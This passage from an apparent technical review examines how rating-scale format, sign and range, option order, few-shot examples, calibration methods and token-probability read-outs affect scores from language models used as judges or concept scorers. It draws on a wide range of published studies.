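Some of the shift between formats is rounding. A 3-point ordinal scale has only the rescaled values 0, 0.5 and 1. If a model's continuous scores were spread evenly, rounding each to the nearest of these would move it by 0.125 on average and change the category of one text in six. The measured shift on 3-point scales was 0.146, so rounding could account for most of it. On 21-point scales, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013 and change the category of fewer than 2% of texts. But the measured shift on those scales was 0.078, and 18% to 20% of texts changed category at every scale length.

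Variation between repeated runs is harder to rule out as a cause of the category changes. The three open models ran at a temperature of 1, so some texts would probably have changed category even on the same scale. Unlike Mamaev and colleagues, Jo and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary when the same prompt is repeated.

### What zero means

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Depending on which feature of the scale changed, 8% to 10% of film reviews changed sentiment category, and 13% to 15% of news sentences changed political-leaning category. For toxicity, 29% to 40% changed category, most often when the scale's sign changed.

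Sentiment and political leaning are bipolar concepts, which run between two opposites with a neutral point in the middle. Toxicity is unipolar, running from absent to strong. A scale from −5 to +5 suits sentiment, but a toxicity of −3 has no obvious meaning. The prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a comment with no toxicity, so a harmless comment should have got −5, but the models often seem to have given it 0. On the continuous signed scales, 47% to 52% of comments fell in the high category, compared with 12% to 22% on the continuous unsigned scales.

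Suppose a model gives a mildly rude comment 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, which rescales to 0.4 and falls in the middle category. If the model treats 0 as "not toxic" on the scale from −5 to +5, it uses only the positive half, and the equivalent score is +2. This rescales to (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.7, which falls in the high category. In general, a rescaled score of u becomes (1 + u) / 2, so every low or middle comment moves up one category. If the models had always treated 0 this way, far more than 40% of comments would have changed category, so they must have done it only part of the time.

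Naming the points on the scale may make scores more stable. The prompts for ordinal scales labeled points between the ends and the middle with terms such as "slightly toxic". Across all three tasks, a change of sign altered the category of 16.3% of texts on ordinal scales and 24.4% on continuous ones.

Sign can't fully explain the toxicity results, because at least 29% of comments changed category even when only the format or range changed. Toxicity was also the only unipolar concept in the experiment, so some other feature of the task or the comments could be responsible.

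### People do it too

Survey researchers found the same effect in people decades ago. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a 1988 survey in which 1,032 West German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an 11-point ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered 0 to 10 for about half of them and −5 to +5 for the rest. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 ladder. When the researchers coded both ladders from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

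Schwarz and colleagues tested whether the signed scale raises ratings because people dislike giving themselves a negative number. In an anonymous questionnaire, 101 students rated either themselves or their parents. The signed scale raised both kinds of ratings by about the same amount, which that dislike wouldn't explain very well. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's answers and guessed at the facts behind them. They estimated that someone who rated their satisfaction with their health at −4 had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 times for someone who chose the equivalent point, 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

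Schwarz and colleagues conclude that the numbers change the meaning of the labels. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" means an absence of success, but next to a −5 it suggests failure. Someone who has done all right but had no great successes might choose a low number on the scale that starts at 0 and a number near the middle of the scale that starts at −5. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* reports a similar result from adults in two German cities who rated six politicians by telephone or post.

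### A different question, or a defect?

This makes the models' behaviour on toxicity look fairly reasonable. A signed scale implies that the concept has an opposite, and a reader who interprets it that way answers a slightly different question. The prompt did define the lowest score as "not toxic", but the German survey card also defined −5 as "not at all successful", and the numbers still changed people's answers, so the problem is mostly the scale. Schwarz and colleagues recommended unsigned scales for unipolar concepts, and Jo and colleagues now give the same advice for language models.

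That defence doesn't work for the other two tasks. Negative sentiment is the opposite of positive sentiment whether it is scored as −5 or 0, and a scale from 0 to 20 measures the same thing as a scale from 0 to 10. If the scores change by more than rounding and repeat variation can explain, the scorer has a defect.

For a concept bottleneck, the worst confusion probably involves texts that don't mention the concept. On the three-point scale that Ludan and colleagues use, a review that never mentions the service scores 0 and a review that complains about the waiters scores −1. On a scale from 0 to 10 for quality of service, the complaint belongs near 0, but the review that doesn't mention service could get 0 or 5, depending on how the model interprets the scale. Refitting the prediction layer can correct for a uniform rescaling, but it can't separate two kinds of review that have the same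 score.

### Why rubrics did not help

If scores depend on the scale because the criteria are vague, clearer criteria should reduce the effect, but adding a rubric changed the average sensitivity to each feature of the scale by at most 0.007. The rubric for toxicity listed hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and described the evidence for low and high scores on each. The model scored each item on the requested scale and then gave an overall score.

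This suggests that the model has difficulty turning a judgement into a number. A rubric clarifies what counts as an insult, but not whether a moderate insult is a 4 or a 6. Using the rubric also means the model must make that conversion five more times, on the same scale.

More reasoning made the scores only slightly less sensitive to the rating scale. Jo and colleagues reran the three open models at higher reasoning settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, numerical sensitivity fell by 0.009 for format, 0.006 for range and 0.016 for sign. The share of texts that changed category fell by 1.1 percentage points for format and 2.6 for sign, and did not clearly change for range. For Qwen3.8, the share that changed category with the range rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

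With 40 pairs of scales, three tasks, two prompts and five models, the experiment produced 1,200 estimates of each kind of sensitivity. Jo and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among them each factor explains:

| Factor | Share for numerical sensitivity | Share for semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale design (which pair of scales) | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Scale design and task in combination | 15.8% | 16.0% |
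| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompt (zero-shot or rubric) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

These are shares of the variation in sensitivity to the scale, not of the variation in the scores themselves. The prompt's tiny share means that scores depended on the scale about equally under both prompts, though wording could still affect the scores. Because the model's share is also small, a developer is unlikely to solve the problem by switching to another of these five models.

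### Heaping

A continuous scale from 0 to 10 allows scores such as 6.3, but Jo and colleagues found that scores piled up on whole numbers and on the midpoint. This concentration on a few numbers is called heaping. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8 for negativity.

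A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. The study measured confidence rather than concept scores, but a model writes out both as numbers in the same way.

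Heaping distorts the distances between scores more than their order. On the campaign adverts, the scores from Llama 3.3 70B had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the human reference scores, almost as high as the 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 72B. But Llama's root-mean-square error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 compared with 0.13. Licht and colleagues had already weighted these scores by token probabilities, but this only partly corrects heaping because Llama put nearly all the probability on one number. The distances matter in a bottleneck because the prediction layer multiplies each score by a weight.

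Models may favor certain scores because those numbers appear more often in the text they learn from. Licht and colleagues note that "25 percent" appears about five million times in a public training dataset, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". This could explain a preference for round numbers, but not Llama's preference for 8.

Another possible cause is the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four small open models before and after that training, mostly on judging translations and grammar corrections. On a scale from 0 to 9, the trained versions' scores clustered around 8. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is high when scores form a sharp peak. For English-to-German translations, the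 human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48, while Gemma 7B's rose from 0.27 before training to 128 after.

Despite the heaping, three of the four trained models agreed better with the human scores on those translations than their untrained versions did. The untrained models may have spread out their scores partly because they weren't following the instructions well. Heaping was also much weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, so it depends on the material as well as the training.

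Some of the preference has nothing to do with the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked models for a random number on the rating scale, with no text to judge, and found that some numbers were much more probable than others. They then used this to correct the real scores. For each number y, the correction is

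B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

where U(y) is the probability of y if all the numbers were equally likely and P(y) is its probability when the model picks at random. They add a multiple of B(y) to the raw score of the token before the softmax, which makes the favourite numbers less likely. When the random-number prompt also described the task, this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.62 to 0.71 across five models. Most of the gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had started at only 0.07. On ratings of how helpful an answer is, the average barely moved, from 0.130 to 0.138.

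*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested the effect of renumbering a five-point scale. Models rated the coherence of news summaries from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43 respectively. Qwen 2.5 7B favoured 2 both on the 0-to-4 scale, where it is the midpoint, and on the 2-to-6 scale, where it is the worst score. Some of the 2s on the 2-to-6 scale may not be real scores, because Fujinuma gave the lowest score to any reply the software couldn't read.

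The part of the scale that models favour varies. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided the extremes, whereas the confidence ratings cluster near the top. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the confidence scale to 60, the answers stayed close to 100 instead of spreading over the new range.

### Is there a best scale?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the rating scale on which models agree best with people. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers.

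They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and an error, and estimates

ICC = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(error)]

where σ² is the variance from each source. If the models rated every item exactly one point higher than the students did, an ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, but the ICC would be lower because the raters differ. This is how the average model score compared with the average student score:

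| Scale | ICC | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The 0-to-5 scale's lead over the 0-to-100 scale is small for 150 items, and it isn't consistent. Agreement was best on the 0-to-100 scale for sentence similarity and on the 0-to-10 scale for chatbot answers. Mistral 7B agreed best with the students on the 0-to-100 scale. When Li and colleagues reran Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini at four temperatures, the 0-to-5 scale beat the 0-to-10 scale every time, but not always the 0-to-100 scale.

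The poor result for 0 to 10 may also reflect the students as much as the models. The six men agreed less on that scale, with an ICC of 0.836 compared with 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale, while the six women's ICC hardly changed. Twelve different raters might not show the same drop in agreement.

Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across the three scales, using 5,497 items. The ICC averaged about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. The toxicity result looks very different from that of Jo and colleagues, but Li and colleagues' three scales all start at 0, so they avoid negative toxicity scores, whose meaning is unclear. The texts are also different, and an ICC can be high even when many scores cross a category boundary.

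Other studies favour other scales. Of the five scale lengths Dai and Wang tried, confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones best on 0 to 20 and worst on 0 to 5. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models use long-term memories, chose a five-point scale after a trial with three judge models and 30 samples. All three judges gave the same score 40% of the time on five points and 13.3% on ten. But exact matches are bound to be rarer on a longer scale, and when the researchers grouped neighbouring scores together, agreement was 70% on five points and 63.3% on ten.

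The best number of points on the scale also depends on what the score is for. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, 3-point ordinal scales had the lowest rank correlations with human sentiment ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 on other scales. For political leaning, where the reference labels were just left, centre and right, scores on 3-point ordinal scales matched the labels better than scores on 21-point ones.

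## Do the order of options and the examples shown change the score?

A prompt that offers "high", "low" and "uncertain" has to list them in some order, and it may give each one a letter. If either choice changes the score, the scorer may be biased toward a label, such as the letter A or the word "yes", or toward a position, such as the top of the list. The two biases are easy to confuse because A is nearly always at the top.

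### Telling labels from positions

Imagine two broken scorers that ignore the review. One always picks the letter A, and the other always picks the first option. This is how they would answer four versions of a question about menu variety:

| Options as listed | Always picks A | Always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|
| A. high, B. low | High | High |
| A. low, B. high | Low | Low |
| B. high, A. low | Low | High |
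| B. low, A. high | High | Low |

The first two versions swap the contents of the options and leave the letters in place. Comparing them reveals a preference but doesn't show whether it is for a letter or a position, because both scorers give the same answers. The scorers disagree on the last two versions, which put B first. Removing the letters also separates the two causes, since any remaining preference must be for a position.

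Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran both tests on language models using exam questions. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 got 67.2% of the questions right, but 74.2% when the right answer was always C and 60.9% when it was always D. To measure the bias, they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose answer was A, B, C or D and took the standard deviation of the four figures, which was 5.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5. Shuffling the letters left it at 5.1, but removing them cut it to 1.0, so most of the bias came from the letters. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because without letters GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option. Some models also had position biases, but these followed no clear pattern.

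The answer options in a Text Bottleneck Model are words such as "high", with no letter labels, so a researcher can't swap them between responses as they could with letters. To test whether the language model is biased toward a word, the researcher has to reverse the question so that the same word gives the opposite answer.

### Is there a yes-bias?

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements are, a habit known as acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five models by asking the same questions, mostly about legal texts, in several forms. One form offered two named options. Others asked whether a statement was true, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it. These are GPT-4o's answers to 3,394 English questions:

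| Form of the question | Accepts the statement | Rejects the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two named options | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| Yes-or-no question | 1,249 ("yes") | 2,145 ("no") |
| "Do you agree that...?" | 1,417 ("yes") | 1,977 ("no") |
| "Do you disagree that...?" | 1,476 ("no") | 1,918 ("yes") |

There is no sign of a yes-bias in the second and third rows. The last row doesn't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. Braun compares the 1,476 "no" answers there with the 1,265 rejections in the first row. But in the last row's form, "no" accepts the statement, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,129 times. All five models gave too few "no" answers to this question. A simpler reading is that every reworded form made the models reject the statement more often, whichever word expressed the rejection. Double negatives may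 also have confused them, and the prompts listed "Yes" before "No", which could have led to more "yes" answers in the last row.

The pattern did not hold in German or Polish, and Braun tried only one prompt for each form. But the change in English was large enough that asking "Does the review praise the menu variety? Yes or no" may produce many fewer positive scores than asking whether the review describes the variety as high or low. Some of the extra rejections were right and some were wrong, so neither form can safely be used to judge the accuracy of the other.

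The form of the reply can reverse a model's preference for the first or last option. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, but the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it replied yes or no. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, and most order effects in the other models were small.

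### Newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the MMLU test of moving every correct answer to one position. The figures below are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. None of the models used an extended thinking mode.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five examples |
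|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models generally did better, and reasoning before the answer helped most of the eight models tested. But for GPT-5.2, reasoning left the gap unchanged and worked examples widened it. Its gap was also much larger in Chinese, at 20.8 points.

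Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count changes to individual answers, called flips, instead of gaps in average accuracy. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on) and record whether the chosen content ever changes. They also asked three closed models one version of each question twice, which shows how much disagreement arises with no reordering at all:

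| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Two calls, same order | Two calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Luna's flip rates are high, but most of the disagreement occurs even when the order stays the same. Order made a clear difference only for Luna, where it added about four points. As with rewording, a change after a single reversal may only reflect variation between repeated runs.

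Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models, whose probabilities they could read directly, and found that flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Scores for mixed reviews are therefore the most likely to flip, just as they are the most likely to change when the prompt is reworded.

### Reversed rating scales

Unlike exam questions, which have one right answer, rating scales have neighbouring points that are all somewhat plausible. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models grade chatbot answers from 1 to 5, then reversed the list of score descriptions to run from 5 to 1. Across four datasets, this changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 32% to 46% of Qwen3 8B's. GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the grades E to A changed 18% to 20% of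 GPT-4o's scores. These percentages include any changes that might have occurred if the same prompt had simply been run again, even though the temperature was 0.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used ten orders of a five-point scale, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would pick each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS 120B was close to even.

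A model that tends to pick the last option gives higher scores when the list runs from 1 to 5 and lower scores when the list is reversed. Models differ in which position they tend to pick, so no single order prevents this bias in all of them. Telling the judge models to ignore the order made almost no difference, and writing the scale as prose instead of a list made the bias stronger.

### Averaging over orders, and what it costs

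One remedy for order effects is to score each text under several orders and average the results. A list of n options has n! possible orders, so using all of them quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Using only the n rotations of one list, called cyclic orders, still puts every option in every position exactly once.

| Number of options | Calls for every order | Calls for cyclic orders |
|---|---|---|
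| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 11 |

Scoring 1,000 reviews on ten concepts, with five options and one concept and one review per call, takes 10,000 calls with a single option order, 50,000 with cyclic orders and 1.2 million with all 120 possible orders. Cyclic orders miss some instability. For the open models that Ok and colleagues tested with all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 38% with cyclic orders and 47% with all orders.

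Fewer orders may be enough for a rating scale. Xu and colleagues averaged scores over different numbers of orders and measured how well the averages correlated with human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%, so the benefit came mainly from varying the order, not from making more calls. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The improvement was statistically clear for only 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, mostly where the judge had a strong position preference.

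Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe, which estimates the preference for each letter on a few texts and divides it out of the rest. It assumes that

observed probability ∝ preference for the letter × support for the content

Suppose the options are "high" and "low". With "high" as A, the scorer gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. With "high" as B, it gives each letter 0.5. The preference for a letter is the geometric mean of its probabilities over the two orders. This is √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 for B, or 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling to add up to 1. Dividing each letter's observed probability by the preference for that letter and rescaling again gives "high" a probability of 0.67 in both orders.

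PriDe does this for perhaps 5% of the texts and averages the preferences. It then runs each remaining text in a single order and uses the average to correct the score. In the example with five options, that takes about 12,000 calls instead of 50,000. Using an average is a weakness because the preference may differ from one review to another.

Ok and colleagues show why this matters. Take 100 reviews that a scorer rates in both orders of two options, and suppose that the first position receives 60% of all the answers. Perhaps 20 reviews flip and the scorer always picks the first option for them. Or perhaps 50 flip, with the first option winning for 35 of them and the second for 15. The overall imbalance is the same, but the second scorer is unstable on far more reviews. In general, with every option equally often in every position,

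imbalance of all answers = flip rate × imbalance of the flipped answers

where imbalance is the standard deviation of the shares across positions. In the example, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the first scorer and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the second.

In their tests on open models, PriDe reduced the imbalance of the flipped answers but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining each order with its reverse, by multiplying the two probabilities for each option, removed about a third of the flips. The second result is more useful for a bottleneck that has to explain one review at a time. But while accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so many of the answers that stopped flipping were now consistently wrong.

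### Which examples, and in what order

Scored examples in a prompt raise the same problem. Researchers can similarly separate the causes by reordering a fixed set of examples, or by changing the examples while keeping the pattern of labels. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3, using four examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%.

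They traced much of this to GPT-3's bias towards labels that were common among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. The order of the examples could matter more than how many had each label. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found that orders that worked well with one model did not carry over to others. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Larger models were less sensitive to order, but only on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest, but on separating subjective sentences from objective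 ones, it was still 7.3 points for the largest. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere.

Examples can still bias more recent models. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, adding five examples to the direct-answer prompt raised DeepSeek V3.2's gap between positions from 1.6 to 10.1 points, perhaps because the right answers in the examples were not spread evenly over the letters. The same examples hardly affected DeepSeek V4 or GPT-5.2.

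On a rating scale, an example also shows what a given score looks like, so it can shift the whole range. When Li, Dou and colleagues added one reference answer marked 5, about 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed. The average change across all answers was 0.56 to 0.72 points, roughly twice the effect of reversing the list. Some of this change may be desirable, because the reference answer shows the model how good a 5 has to be. But the scores would probably have been different if the developer had happened to choose a weaker example of a 5.

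Examples at both ends of the scale look safer. Xu and colleagues found that adding two worked examples, one at each end, cut the position preference by about a third, more than any other prompt change they tested. They didn't vary the order of those examples, and few studies seem to have tested example order on rating tasks with current models. A cautious developer can still include the same number of examples for each score and compare a few orders.

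### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction for the combined effect of the labels, examples and order. The developer runs the same prompt on a text with no content, such as "N/A", and treats any preference in the answer as bias. If p(y) is the probability of label y for the real text and b(y) is its probability for the blank one, the calibrated probability is

q(y) = [p(y) / b(y)] / Σₖ [p(k) / b(k)]

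Suppose the model gives a blank text a probability of 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", and gives a real review 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the review's probabilities by the blank text's gives 0.75 / 0.70 = 1.07 for "yes" and 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83 for "no". After rescaling, "yes" has a probability of 1.07 / (1.07 + 0.83), or about 0.56, so the answer is still "yes", but only narrowly. With two labels, the correction has the same effect as raising the threshold for "yes" from 0.50 to 0.70, so a review that started at 0.65 would switch to "no".

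Calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the gain depended on the blank text used. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the blank text and 79.4% with "the man." Lu and colleagues found that calibration improved accuracy, but that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples.

For many concept questions, a blank text is a poor baseline because the question still has a correct answer. For "Does the review mention menu variety?", the right answer for "N/A" is "no", so a good scorer might give 0.98 to "no" and 0.02 to "yes". Calibration would treat that gap as a huge bias and divide later scores by these values. A real review with 0.10 for "yes" and 0.90 for "no" would then get 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 for "yes" and 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92 for "no". After rescaling, "yes" would be 0.84, so calibration would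 have changed a confident and probably correct "no" to a "yes".

*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a related failure in tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. If both sentences are "N/A", they match, so the model has a good reason to lean towards "yes". The paper instead uses the average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled texts as the baseline. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the dataset, which at least keeps its vocabulary.

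Neither alternative fully solves the problem for rare concepts. If only 5% of reviews mention menu variety, a low average for "yes" is correct, and dividing by it would produce far too many positive scores. Permuting lettered options on real reviews needs no baseline text, but it can't correct a preference for the word "yes".

### Scoring several concepts in one call

Butler and colleagues ask the model to score all ten features of a text in one request, which is much cheaper than ten requests. But each answer depends on the ones already written, so a +1 for food quality could make a +1 for service more likely even if the review never mentions the staff.

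Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of the criteria in such a request affects the scores. Six judges rated stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, using a 1-to-5 scale and giving no explanations. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest effect was for Qwen3.5 9B on the summaries, where one criterion's average score differed by 0.80 points between the positions where it scored highest and lowest. The same model's engagement scores for stories were 0.52 points above their overall average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

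In the restaurant example, a developer could get a different service score by asking about the food first. Moving a criterion also moves its description within the prompt, so these results don't prove that the earlier answers caused the change. A more direct test would be to keep the order fixed, replace an earlier answer by hand and check whether a later score changes.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether mentioning a prior score changes a model's rating. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and had a prior score, which the researchers had chosen at random below 4. The note lowered the average rating by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning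 to disregard the note reduced the effect in the setting where the researchers tested them.

The models may have reacted more to being told that an earlier attempt had failed than to the prior score. Adding the note about that attempt changed the token probabilities a lot, but changing the prior score in it changed them little. This pattern was clearest for GPT-4.1. The prior score was also for the same quality as the new one, so the experiment shows that an earlier judgement can influence a later one, but not that a score for food influences a score for service.

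Human raters have a similar problem, called the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in models and trained essay markers, after adjusting for the overall quality of the essay. The effect was generally no stronger in the models than in the markers, and often weaker. On one set of essays, the models' values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human markers. On a second set, the models' values ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for human markers.

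Long definitions may add to the interference. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword descriptions generally worked better than long guidelines when models scored several traits separately, while long guidelines often worked better for a single overall score. The paper suggests that long descriptions impose too many constraints at once. If so, detailed response guides that help a model score one concept could make its scores worse when the prompt includes guides for ten concepts.

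## Is a score read from token probabilities better than one the model writes out?

Instead of storing the answer that a language model writes, a developer can calculate a score from its token probabilities. Developers mostly choose among four read-outs:

| Read-out | What the developer stores | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| Written category or rating | The answer the model writes, such as "high" or 4 | Verbalized |
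| Written probability | A percentage the model writes, such as "80% likely" | Verbalized |
| Normalized yes-probability | P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] | Token-probability |
| Probability-weighted mean | Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s), summed over the scale points s | Token-probability |

The divisions in the last two rows exclude probability on tokens that aren't valid answers. If the scale has two points, 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the weighted mean equals the normalized yes-probability.

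Suppose a model is about to rate a review's menu variety from 1 to 5, and the five ratings have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20. With greedy decoding it writes the most likely rating, or mode, which is 4. The weighted mean is

1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.70

If a second review has probabilities of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, the model again writes 4, but the mean is 4.40, so the written ratings don't show the difference between the two reviews.

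Small disturbances also affect the two kinds of score differently. Suppose a harmless rewording of the prompt moves P(yes) from 0.49 to 0.51, with the rest on "no". The written answer flips, so a 0-or-1 score changes by 1, while the yes-probability changes by 0.02. If the concept has a weight of 1.2 in the prediction layer, the logit moves by 1.2 with the written score and by 0.024 with the probability.

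The continuous score isn't more stable on average than the written answer. If 1,000 reviews have yes-probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a rewording raises each by 0.02, about 20 written answers flip from no to yes. Counting no as 0 and yes as 1, the average change is 0.02 for both kinds of score. But for a classifier that has to explain each prediction, a small change in every score does much less harm than a complete reversal in a few.

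### What the extra detail is worth

The most direct evidence from a bottleneck-style classifier comes from *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), which used the open model Flan-T5-XXL to answer yes-or-no questions about hospital notes, then fitted a logistic regression to the answers. One version used the normalized probability of "yes". The other used a binary feature, which was 1 if "yes" was the most likely token and 0 otherwise.

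AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Switching from continuous to binary features lowered AUROC by 0.023 for predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days, the smallest loss, and by 0.088 for predicting death in hospital, the largest. For sorting chest x-ray reports, with 105 questions written by a radiologist, the loss was 0.060. Some of this loss may come from too high a cut-off, because a model that rarely gives "yes" a high probability would then produce mostly zeros.

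Automated judging gives a similar result. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, could identify which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The mean of a model's judgment distribution beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one benchmark, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3% when the models rated each answer separately from 1 to 9 with no written reasoning.

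Nearly all of this gain came from pairs where the model wrote the same rating for both answers, which happened in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean still picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. On the other pairs, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate. So the probabilities mainly help separate texts that would otherwise get the same rating.

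When Wang and colleagues lengthened the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's ties rose slightly to 20% when the mode was used as the score. This fits the earlier evidence that written scores cluster on a few numbers. For developers who need whole numbers, rounding the mean usually worked slightly better than taking the mode.

### Rating one text at a time or comparing pairs

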